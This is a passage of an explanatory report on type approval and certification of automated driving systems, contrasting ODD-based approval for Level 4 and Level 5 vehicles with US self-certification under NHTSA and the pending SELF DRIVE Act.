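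Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix (2026), in *Type Approval for ADS*, examine mismatches between regulations on automated vehicles and propose an approach centred on the ODD. This makes sense for Level 4, where the authority that approves the vehicle and the one that permits it on a given road can refer to the same list of conditions. For Level 5, the two authorities would need to agree on a description of the target operational domain instead.

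### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal body approves a new model before sale. A company could therefore sell a car it called Level 5 if the car met the existing standards and state law allowed it to operate. NHTSA could still investigate defects and seek a recall.

The UN regulation will not change this automatically. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked for public comment on the draft, partly to consider how the American position could relate to future domestic action. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own rules, though the text may influence American regulators. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and is intended to replace the current mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework.

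Federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, which will make it difficult to write one for an unlimited domain. An objective test has to specify the road, speed, obstacle and weather so that two laboratories get the same result. A set of such tests can show that a car meets a minimum standard in those conditions. To assess a Level 5 claim, NHTSA would also need a legal way to judge the manufacturer's evidence about conditions the tests don't cover.
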